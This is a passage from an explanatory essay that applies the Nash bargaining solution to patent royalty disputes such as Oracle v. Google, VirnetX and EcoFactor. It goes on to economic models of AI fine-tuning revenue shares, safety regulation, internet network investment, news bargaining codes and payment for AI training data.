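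The Federal Circuit rejected the 25 percent rule in *Uniloc v. Microsoft* (2011). The patent concerned software that checks whether a copy of a program is licensed. Uniloc's expert valued this feature at $10 per copy, a figure taken from a Microsoft document, and assigned a quarter of that to Uniloc. Multiplying $2.50 by about 226 million copies of Office and Windows gave $565 million, and the jury awarded $388 million. The court called the rule "a fundamentally flawed tool" because it had no connection to the facts of the case, and it upheld an order for a new trial on damages.

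The expert also considered the Georgia-Pacific factors and decided that they cancelled out. The court held that adjusting an arbitrary starting point does not fix it. Epstein adds that an expert who knew where the adjustments should end could just as well start from 10 per cent or from zero.

Nash's rule at least takes the user's alternatives into account. If a licence adds 100 to the user's profit and a workaround adds 90, the user would pay no more than 10 for the licence. A royalty of a quarter of the profit would be 25, while Nash's rule gives 5, half of the most the user would pay. The law firm Fenwick & West described experts turning to Nash's solution as a new way to justify a starting point, in this case an equal split of the profit that the patent adds.

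### *Oracle v. Google*

Oracle owned patents and copyrights in Java, a widely used software platform, and claimed that Google's Android infringed them. Its expert, the economist Iain Cockburn, used the Nash solution to estimate a royalty of about $2.6 billion. Oracle America (2011) defended his report by calling the solution a standard method and pointing out that a consulting firm working for Google had praised the same approach in an article.

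Alsup excluded the testimony in July 2011. Cockburn had not shown that Nash's axioms suited the case, and Alsup thought the method would mislead jurors by "clothing a fifty-percent assumption in an impenetrable facade of mathematics". He reproduced a page of equations from an article by William Choi and Roy Weinstein and said that no jury could follow them.

The equations are less forbidding than they look. Multiplied by the number of units sold, the last one becomes

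total royalty = (joint profit + owner's fallback − user's fallback)/2.

In Sidak's example this is (100 + 0 − 40)/2, or 30, a calculation a jury could follow. Alsup was also too quick to assume that half of the surplus would usually equal half of the infringer's profit. That is true only if the infringer has no worthwhile alternative and the owner loses nothing by licensing.

His other objections were stronger. Cockburn had valued Java and Android as a whole, although the patents covered only parts of each, so even a precise rule would have divided the wrong surplus. There was also real evidence of what the parties might have agreed. In 2006 Sun, which owned Java at the time, had reportedly offered Google a licence worth about $100 million, and Google had refused. Alsup suggested starting from that offer, reducing it because the licence covered much more than the patents in the case, and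 increasing it because in 2006 nobody knew whether the patents were valid and infringed. If both sides had seen a 50% chance that they were, for example, a royalty of 15 in a real deal would correspond to 30 in the imaginary one, which assumes validity and infringement.

Google wanted the rejected offer to be an upper limit. Alsup refused, because Google might have preferred risking a lawsuit to paying a fair price.

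### *VirnetX v. Cisco*

Other trial judges disagreed about whether experts could use Nash's rule, sometimes within the same district. One in California let an expert use it in 2012 as a check on a fuller analysis of the Georgia-Pacific factors. Another allowed it that year because the expert had tied the calculation to competition in the market and the owner's policy of exploiting its own patents. In *Suffolk v. AOL* (2013), a judge in Virginia excluded an equal split as no different from the 25 per cent rule, even though the expert had considered the factors before applying Nash's rule.

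The Federal Circuit considered the question in 2014. VirnetX owned patents on secure communication over networks and had sued Apple and several other companies. A jury found that Apple's FaceTime video calls and a feature for private connections infringed the patents, and awarded VirnetX $368 million. VirnetX's expert, Weinstein, who co-wrote the article with the equations, had given the jury three estimates of damages.

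| Method | Estimated damages |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent of the price of each device, for both features | $708 million |
| Nash split of the profit from adding a front-facing camera, for FaceTime only | $588 million |
| Nash split of the profit on the 18 per cent of sales that depended on FaceTime | $606 million |

In both Nash estimates, Weinstein started from an equal split and then reduced VirnetX's share to 45 per cent because Apple had more bargaining power. He gave no evidence for the size of this reduction.

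The court threw out the award, partly for reasons unrelated to Nash. The first method charged a royalty on entire phones, including their screens and processors, and the trial judge had given the jury a faulty instruction about this. The court also rejected both Nash estimates. Chief Judge Sharon Prost wrote of the theorem, "It itself asserts nothing about what situations in the real world fit those premises." An expert who relies on it must show that the premises fit the case, and Weinstein had not tried to. Prost added that jurors who heard about an equal split first might be reluctant to move far from it, whatever the facts of the case. But she praised the Nash method for considering only the extra profit from the patent, which the 25 per cent rule had not done.

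VirnetX still won a later judgment, which the Federal Circuit affirmed without giving reasons in *VirnetX Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2019).

### Is the equal split a result or an assumption?

When two companies divide money, the equal split is close to being an assumption. If each company values every extra dollar equally, the equal split follows once we accept that the bargain is efficient and that the parties differ only in their units and fallbacks. The court was right that the theorem can't show this was true of Apple and a much smaller company in 2009.

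The Federal Circuit's demand for proof is harder to justify if an expert must prove every one of Nash's premises. Nash assumed rational bargainers who know each other's preferences. Few real executives fit that description, but the law already bases royalties on a negotiation between imaginary ones. Under Judge Alsup's instructions for that negotiation, the bargainers are reasonable and objective, know every alternative to the patent, and assume that it is valid. They are much closer to Nash's bargainers than Apple's real negotiators were. The premise that most needs evidence is that their bargaining weights are equal.

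If delay is the main pressure to settle, the two sides' discount rates could provide such evidence. At the rates of 15 and 5 per cent a year used earlier, a small patent company bargaining with a more patient manufacturer would get only a quarter of the surplus, so Weinstein's 45 per cent would be far too high. An expert could at least defend a figure reached this way by pointing to borrowing costs.

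The choice of fallback can matter even more, and the court did not discuss it. In Sidak's example, the royalty is 30 because the user's disagreement payoff is the value of the workaround. This makes sense if the talks might break down by chance, or if the user could sell a product with the workaround while the talks continue. But if the user has to abandon the talks for good to adopt the workaround, and neither side earns anything while they negotiate, the outside-option principle implies that the workaround has no effect unless it is worth more than 50 to the user. The royalty would then be 50, which Sidak calls a mistake. It would still be 50 after the user had built the product and the workaround was worth only 10. An expert therefore has to explain how the talks could fail before choosing between 30 and 50.

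The worry about anchoring jurors is reasonable, but it applies to almost any number an expert mentions first, including a royalty from another licence. It also matters less when a judge decides without a jury, as Comparative Patent Remedies' blog post *Federal Circuit Trashes Nash* (2014) points out. The post also makes the more troubling point that an expert who may not assume any division of the extra profit can hardly use that profit to calculate a royalty. Experts would then rely on comparable licences, even where comparing the patent with the next-best alternative would be more accurate. A reader added that makers of original and generic drugs never voluntarily sign comparable licences. Awarding nothing for lack of proof would amount to giving the patent owner none of the extra profit, a split no better tied to the facts.

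Lawyers disagreed about whether Nash's method could still be used after the VirnetX opinion. Law360's *A Guide To Understanding Fed. Circ.'s VirnetX Opinion* (2014) argued that the opinion did not logically exclude the method, though trial judges might demand more of patent owners in practice. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thought the court had effectively ended its use, because Nash's idealized conditions would rarely hold in a patent case.

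### Sidak's alternative

Sidak argues that courts can still divide a surplus without Nash. His formula is

royalty = L + s(H − L),

where L is the least the owner would accept, H is the most the user would pay, and s is the owner's share of the surplus. He proposes to find s from a real licence, signed by a company whose bargaining power was similar to the user's. If L is 10, H is 45 and that company paid 17, the owner got 7 of the 35 available, so s is 20 per cent. The royalty is then 10 + 0.2 × 35 = 17.

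This is the royalty we started with, because Sidak calculates the share from where the other company's payment falls in the present user's range. The same would happen for any L and H, so the calculation adds nothing to the statement that the user should pay what the other company paid.

The method would be of some use if we calculated s from the other company's own range. Suppose that company would have paid at most 24. The surplus in its deal was then only 14, so by paying 17 it gave the owner half. Applying the same share to the present user gives 10 + 0.5 × 35 = 27.50. But this requires knowing the most that a company outside the lawsuit would have paid, which is rarely public, and assuming that the owner's share is the same in both deals.

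Sidak's formula is the weighted Nash solution for money, with s as the owner's bargaining weight. He says that his approach rests on common sense instead of game theory, yet he expects a stronger owner to get more than the midpoint of the range, which is Nash's equal split, and a weaker owner to get less. His method answers the Federal Circuit's objection only to the extent that the evidence for s is good. In his example, three users of different strength keep 60, 40 and 20 per cent of the same surplus of 35 and pay royalties of 24, 31 and 38, but he says that he chose the percentages only as examples.

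An expert may also count the same fact twice. Sidak lists a party's alternatives among the sources of its bargaining power, although they already determine the range. In the first example, the workaround already reduces the royalty from 50 to 30, so an expert needs a separate reason to lower the owner's share as well.

### *EcoFactor v. Google*

Comparable licences have since become harder to use as well. In May 2025, the full Federal Circuit ruled on their use. This was its first full-court ruling in an ordinary invention-patent case since 2018, according to Sterne Kessler's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*. A jury had awarded EcoFactor $20 million because Google's Nest thermostats infringed one of its patents. EcoFactor's expert, David Kennedy, had testified that three other companies agreed to pay a rate per thermostat, redacted in the published opinion, and that Google should pay the same.

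In *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*, Chief Judge Moore (2025) found that the licences did not support this. Each licensee had paid a lump sum, and the rate appeared only in an introductory clause that recorded what EcoFactor believed to be reasonable. Two of the licences added that the payment "is not based upon sales and does not reflect or constitute a royalty". EcoFactor's chief executive testified that the lump sums came from multiplying the rate by sales, but nobody at EcoFactor had seen the sales figures. The court ordered a new trial on damages. Two of the ten judges dissented from this part of the decision.

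Sidak converts a lump sum into a per-unit royalty by dividing it by the number of units that the parties expected to sell, so the missing figures matter. A payment of $1 million means $2 a unit if they expected to sell 500,000 units and 50 cents if they expected to sell 2 million. Moore accepted that the licences could be evidence of what EcoFactor would take, but they did not show what the other companies thought the patent was worth, so in a bargaining model they provide information about only one side.

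The case applied a standard that covers all expert testimony, although it did not involve Nash's rule. Since 2023, the federal rule on experts has stated explicitly that the side calling the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Moore treated this as a clarification of existing law and stressed that the judge must decide the question before the jury hears the expert. In *Federal Circuit tightens standard for patent damages experts*, the law firm White & Case expects almost any mistake in admitting a damages expert to lead to a new trial. Moore also repeated that there can be more than one reliable way to estimate a royalty. That leaves some room for a bargaining model if the expert has evidence for the fallbacks and weights as well as the profits.

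## Digital platforms, news and AI models

In a patent case, the invention already exists when a court imagines the negotiation. But when two companies agree in advance how to share the income from a new AI product, or a platform agrees to pay for news, the terms also affect how much gets produced, and therefore the size of the surplus being divided.

### Sharing the revenue from an AI model

The most capable AI models are general-purpose. A firm that wants to use one for a particular job, such as reading medical scans, often trains it further on its own data, a step called fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) analyzes the deal between the maker of a general model and such a firm, using the Nash solution and several alternatives to it.

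The maker and the specialist first agree on the share δ of revenue that the maker will receive. The maker then builds the model to a performance level x, at a cost of c₀x². Finally, the specialist improves it by y, at a cost of c₁y². Revenue equals the final performance, x + y. Without an agreement, both get nothing.

We can solve the model by working backwards. The specialist receives 1 − δ of each extra unit of revenue, so it keeps improving the model until the next unit would cost more than that. The maker does the same with its own share. Their choices are therefore

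x = δ/(2c₀) and y = (1 − δ)/(2c₁),

and their profits are

maker: δ²/(4c₀) + δ(1 − δ)/(2c₁)

specialist: (1 − δ)²/(4c₁) + δ(1 − δ)/(2c₀).

The first term in each line is what a company earns from its own work after paying for it. The second is its share of the revenue from the other company's work.

Suppose c₀ is 1 and c₁ is 4, so improvements are much more expensive for the specialist. The profits simplify to δ(1 + δ)/8 for the maker and (1 − δ)(1 + 7δ)/16 for the specialist. The Nash solution maximizes their product, which gives the maker about 69 per cent of the revenue. The table compares this with other rules.

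| Rule | Maker's share | Maker's profit | Specialist's profit | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.62 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.359 |
| Nash | 0.69 | 0.146 | 0.113 | 0.384 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.76 | 0.167 | 0.095 | 0.409 |
| Largest total profit | 0.80 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 0.425 |

Both companies care only about money, but the Nash solution does not equalize their profits here because they can bargain only over a percentage, which has to motivate them as well as divide the proceeds. If they could add a fixed payment, they would set the maker's share at 0.80, where total profit is largest, and the maker would pay the specialist about 0.049. Each would then earn 0.131.

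Laufer and colleagues call the last rule in the table the "vertical monopoly" solution, but a single company that controlled both businesses would earn 0.3125, compared with a total of 0.2625 under the best sharing agreement. When two companies share the revenue, each pays the full cost of its own work but gets only part of the benefit, so both do too little.

### Why a party may want less than everything

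If the specialist could dictate the terms, it would still give the maker three sevenths of the revenue. It would earn 0.143 that way, but only 0.063 if it kept everything, because the maker would then build nothing. Any smaller share for the maker leaves both companies worse off, so they disagree only about where the maker's share should fall between three sevenths and 1.

A maker in the same position would keep all the revenue, because the specialist's work is too expensive to be worth encouraging. If the costs were reversed, the maker would keep only four sevenths. Laufer and colleagues compare this with Apple, which lets outside developers build iPhone apps and shares the revenue with them because the apps make its product better.

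The results depend on the companies agreeing on the revenue share before they invest. If they bargained afterwards, the money they had already spent would not affect the negotiation, and Nash's rule would split the revenue equally. The maker would expect this and invest less, an example of the hold-up problem that also arises with patents. Its profit would be 0.094 instead of 0.146.

They also depend on what happens without a deal. A fallback of zero assumes that the specialist has no other model to build on. If it could earn 0.05 from a rival's model while the talks continued, the maker's Nash share would fall from 0.69 to 0.62. If it could earn the 0.05 only by leaving for good, the maker's share would stay at 0.69 under the outside-option principle, because the deal already gives the specialist 0.113.

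### Users, the public and other specialists

Neither company's profit includes what users gain from a better product. In the example, performance would be highest, at 0.5, if the maker received all the revenue. Users who care only about performance would prefer that split to the Nash solution, even though the specialist would earn nothing. The model also leaves out harm to third parties. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a social objective would have to include consumers and other people affected by the technology. They present the bargaining rules as proposals for sharing the benefits, not as predictions of what companies will do.

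They also extend the model to many specialists and more general costs. Some specialists improve the model before selling it, some sell it unchanged, and others decide not to use it. A specialist sells it unchanged if its share of the revenue covers its initial costs but a small improvement would cost more than it brought in.

The Nash solution is harder to justify in this version. If one specialist refuses a deal, the others can still go ahead, so no specialist has the veto that Nash's rule assumes. Nash-in-Nash, which divides each pair's surplus separately, might fit better.

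### Safety rules that backfire

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator who sets minimum safety levels before the companies negotiate. In the simplest version, the companies invest in safety instead of performance, and a safer product earns more revenue. If both cost coefficients are 1 and there is no regulation, the final safety level is 0.50 however the companies split the revenue. With an equal split, each company earns 0.1875.

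Suppose the regulator requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.49 but requires nothing of the maker. If the shares stay equal, the maker does best by investing nothing, because the specialist has to make up the difference and can still earn a tiny profit. The maker's profit rises to 0.245, the specialist's falls to 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49. A requirement of 0.45 would reduce safety to 0.45.

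Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some requirement below the unregulated level that has this effect, as long as both companies get part of the revenue. The proof takes the shares as fixed, so it does not depend on the Nash solution or any other bargaining rule. They also check numerically what happens when the companies bargain after learning the requirement. In the example with a requirement of 0.49, safety still falls under the Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

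But bargaining can make the problem less common. With a requirement of 0.45, the Nash solution reduces the maker's share to just under 0.20. At that share, the maker no longer gains by leaving all the work to the specialist, so it keeps investing and safety stays at 0.50. With a requirement of 0.49, the maker's share would have to be below 0.04 to keep it investing. The Nash solution instead gives the maker about a quarter of the revenue, so safety falls and each company earns 0.125, a third less than without regulation.

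Requirements for both companies can work much better. Suppose the maker has to reach 0.5 and the specialist 1. With equal shares, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. These are the levels a single owner of both businesses would choose. Each company wants the other to invest more but cannot rely on a promise to do so, and regulation makes the promise binding.

This result is encouraging partly because the model assumes that customers pay for safety. A company has less reason to welcome regulation if the main risk is to people who never buy its product. Laufer and colleagues also simulate a version in which companies choose both safety and performance. In that version, weak requirements aimed mainly at the specialist can still reduce safety, and requirements for both companies can still make each better off.

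### Paying for internet networks

Internet providers argue that companies such as Google and Meta should help pay for the networks that carry their content. *Content and Access Networks Synergies* (Agarwal and Manjunath, 2025) models how content companies would share this cost. The network treats all content alike, so one company's investment in it also benefits its rivals. Each company can also invest in its own delivery system, for example by storing videos closer to viewers.

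When the companies act separately, usually only one of them pays for the shared network and the rest benefit for free. To model bargaining, Agarwal and Manjunath apply the Nash solution to the whole group. They assume that if the talks fail, nobody invests in the shared network, although each company still invests in its own system. The better these private systems are, the less the companies gain from a joint agreement.

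They find that bargaining leads to at least as much network investment as would maximize total profit, and sometimes more. Suppose, ignoring the private systems, that a network investment of Q brings in 6 ln(1 + Q) for a large company and ln(1 + Q) for a small one. The large company would invest 5 by itself. Total profit is highest at an investment of 6, but the Nash solution is about 7.5, all paid by the large company. Nash's rule favors a more equal division, and the large company can't pay the small one directly. It can transfer some of the benefit only by spending more on the network, which lowers total profit.

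The assumption that nobody invests if the talks fail is hard to defend, because the large company would invest 5 anyway. If we use that as the fallback, the Nash solution is an investment of 6, and the small company pays about 0.11 of it. Agarwal and Manjunath suggest that a policy resembling their bargaining game could produce substantial investment, but part of that investment results from assuming an unrealistically bad fallback. The internet provider takes no part in the bargaining, so we cannot tell from the model how much content companies would agree to pay it.

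### Free use or permission

In disputes over news and AI training data, the law largely determines the disagreement point. Suppose that a publisher's archive is worth 100 to an AI company and that its use would cost the publisher 20 in lost readers. If the law allows free use, the company can take the archive without a deal, so the disagreement point is (100, −20). An agreement adds nothing, and the publisher gets no payment. If the law requires permission, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and a deal creates a surplus of 80. The company then pays 60, which covers the publisher's loss and gives it half of the surplus.

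When the law is unclear, the payment falls between these amounts. If both sides think a court is equally likely to allow free use or require permission, and a lawsuit would cost them the same, they settle on 30. A court ruling can therefore greatly change the publisher's bargaining power, even if its archive is no more valuable.

By 2025, American courts had not settled whether fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, covers training AI models on copyrighted work. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) describes two rulings from 2025. In one, the court held that fair use protected Anthropic's training on books it had bought but did not cover copies it had downloaded from pirate websites. In the other, the court ruled for Meta on similar facts but stressed that the authors who sued might have won with better evidence.

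### News bargaining codes

Australia's code for news media took effect in 2021. As Sandrini and Somogyi (2023) explain in *News Media Bargaining Codes*, platforms and publishers must first negotiate in good faith. If they fail to agree, arbitrators choose one side's final offer, although they can adjust the offers if neither is in the public interest. The payment that each side expects from arbitration therefore replaces free use of the news as the disagreement point.

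A platform may still be able to avoid paying by removing news, which limits what arbitrators can award. If news is worth 40 to a platform and the platform expects an award of 50, it does better by removing the news. Meta did this in Canada in August 2023, after the country passed a similar law, the Online News Act. Google instead agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

In Australia, the platforms had signed private agreements worth more than 200 million Australian dollars. Rod Sims, the former head of the country's competition authority, put this at almost 20 per cent of the cost of journalists' salaries. But Meta announced in 2024 that it would not renew its deals. That December, the government proposed a charge on large platforms that they could reduce by paying publishers. The charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news, so platforms could no longer avoid paying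 by removing it.

Sandrini and Somogyi (2026), in *News media bargaining codes*, study how large the payments should be. They model a regulator who sets a payment for each unit of news quality, rather than using the Nash solution. The publisher then decides how much to invest. Better news attracts more people to the platform, but it also makes the publisher a stronger competitor for advertising. The platform may therefore pay something voluntarily, though less than would be best for society.

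In the model's simplest case, the platform's benefit from paying peaks at the voluntary rate and falls to zero at twice that rate. Above that point, a threat to remove news is credible. With one set of values that satisfies the model's assumptions, the voluntary rate is 0.23, the threat becomes credible above 0.46, and the best rate for society is 1.20. A regulator who wants the platform to keep showing news therefore can't set a rate close to the best one for society.

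We can also apply Nash's rule to their model. Without a deal, the publisher makes no additional investment and neither side gains anything. In the simplest case, the publisher's gain is proportional to the square of the rate r, and the platform's is proportional to r(2v − r), where v is the voluntary rate. The product of these gains is largest at r = 1.5v, or 0.35 in the example. Bargaining would raise the payment above what the platform would offer voluntarily but leave it far below 1.20, because the two companies ignore most of the benefit to consumers.

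In *News Bargaining Codes* (2023), MIT economist Charles Angelucci points out that the codes let platforms and publishers negotiate the terms rather than having an outsider fix the payment. He also doubts that the two sides could agree on a measure of news quality. A lump sum would avoid this problem but might give publishers little reason to produce more news.

Payments can also affect which news people see. Sandrini and Somogyi cite a study by Marita Freimane, which found that Google News in Australia seemed to replace local publishers with international ones that the code did not cover. This is a subtler version of the threat to remove news, since the platform can reduce what it owes while still showing news. In Sandrini and Somogyi's model, better summaries on the platform, including AI-written ones, can eventually leave consumers worse off.

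### Bargaining over training data

Dai and colleagues compare three ways of paying people whose work AI companies use for training. Under free use, the price is zero, and creators in their model make no effort. This prediction is too extreme for writers and artists who also earn money from their audiences, but those earnings may shrink if AI products replace the original work.

If the law requires permission, creators get paid, but Dai and colleagues don't use the Nash solution here either. They assume that a single AI company sets the prices and creators decide how much to produce at those prices. Suppose two creators produce unrelated work, each unit of effort is worth 1 to the company, and an effort of h costs a creator h²/2. The company pays 0.5 per unit, and each creator supplies 0.5 units. The company earns 0.5, and the creators earn 0.125 each. The total gain would be largest if each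 creator supplied 1 unit, but the company would then have to pay 1 for every unit and would make no profit.

The low price reduces original work the most. When many people produce similar material, the value of each person's extra effort falls quickly, so a fall in the price has less effect on how much the company wants to buy. In the model, highly original creators supply half the ideal effort, while those in a large market of similar creators supply about 79 per cent.

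Dai and colleagues use the Nash solution only in the third arrangement, in which an organization negotiates for all the creators together. They use the weighted version, with the creators' combined gain on one side and the AI company's on the other. The contract pays for effort at the ideal rate and divides the surplus with a separate fixed payment, which can go in either direction. It can therefore encourage the right amount of work and also share the benefit. The model maker and the specialist could not do both with a single revenue percentage.

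If both sides in the example have equal weights and earn nothing without a deal, the company earns 0.5 and each creator 0.25. Creators earn twice as much as when the company sets the price, and the company earns the same. But if collective talks failed, the company might go back to buying from creators individually. If the profits from those individual deals are the disagreement point, the company earns 0.625 and each creator about 0.19.

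The law can therefore affect future work differently from an existing archive. Free use strengthens an AI company's position by letting it take an archive without paying. In this model, however, nobody produces new work if the company can use it for free, so the company has nothing to take. For future work, requiring permission therefore gives the company a better fallback in collective talks. As Dai and colleagues note, the company could also avoid the lack of new work by paying for it in advance, since a contract can reward creators even where the law would let the company copy the finished work for free.

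The solution proposed by Dai and colleagues also assumes that the organization knows everyone's costs, can measure effort and acts faithfully for its members. They call it a benchmark rather than a finished policy. An organization that misjudged how original each creator's work was could underpay the same people the AI company underpays.
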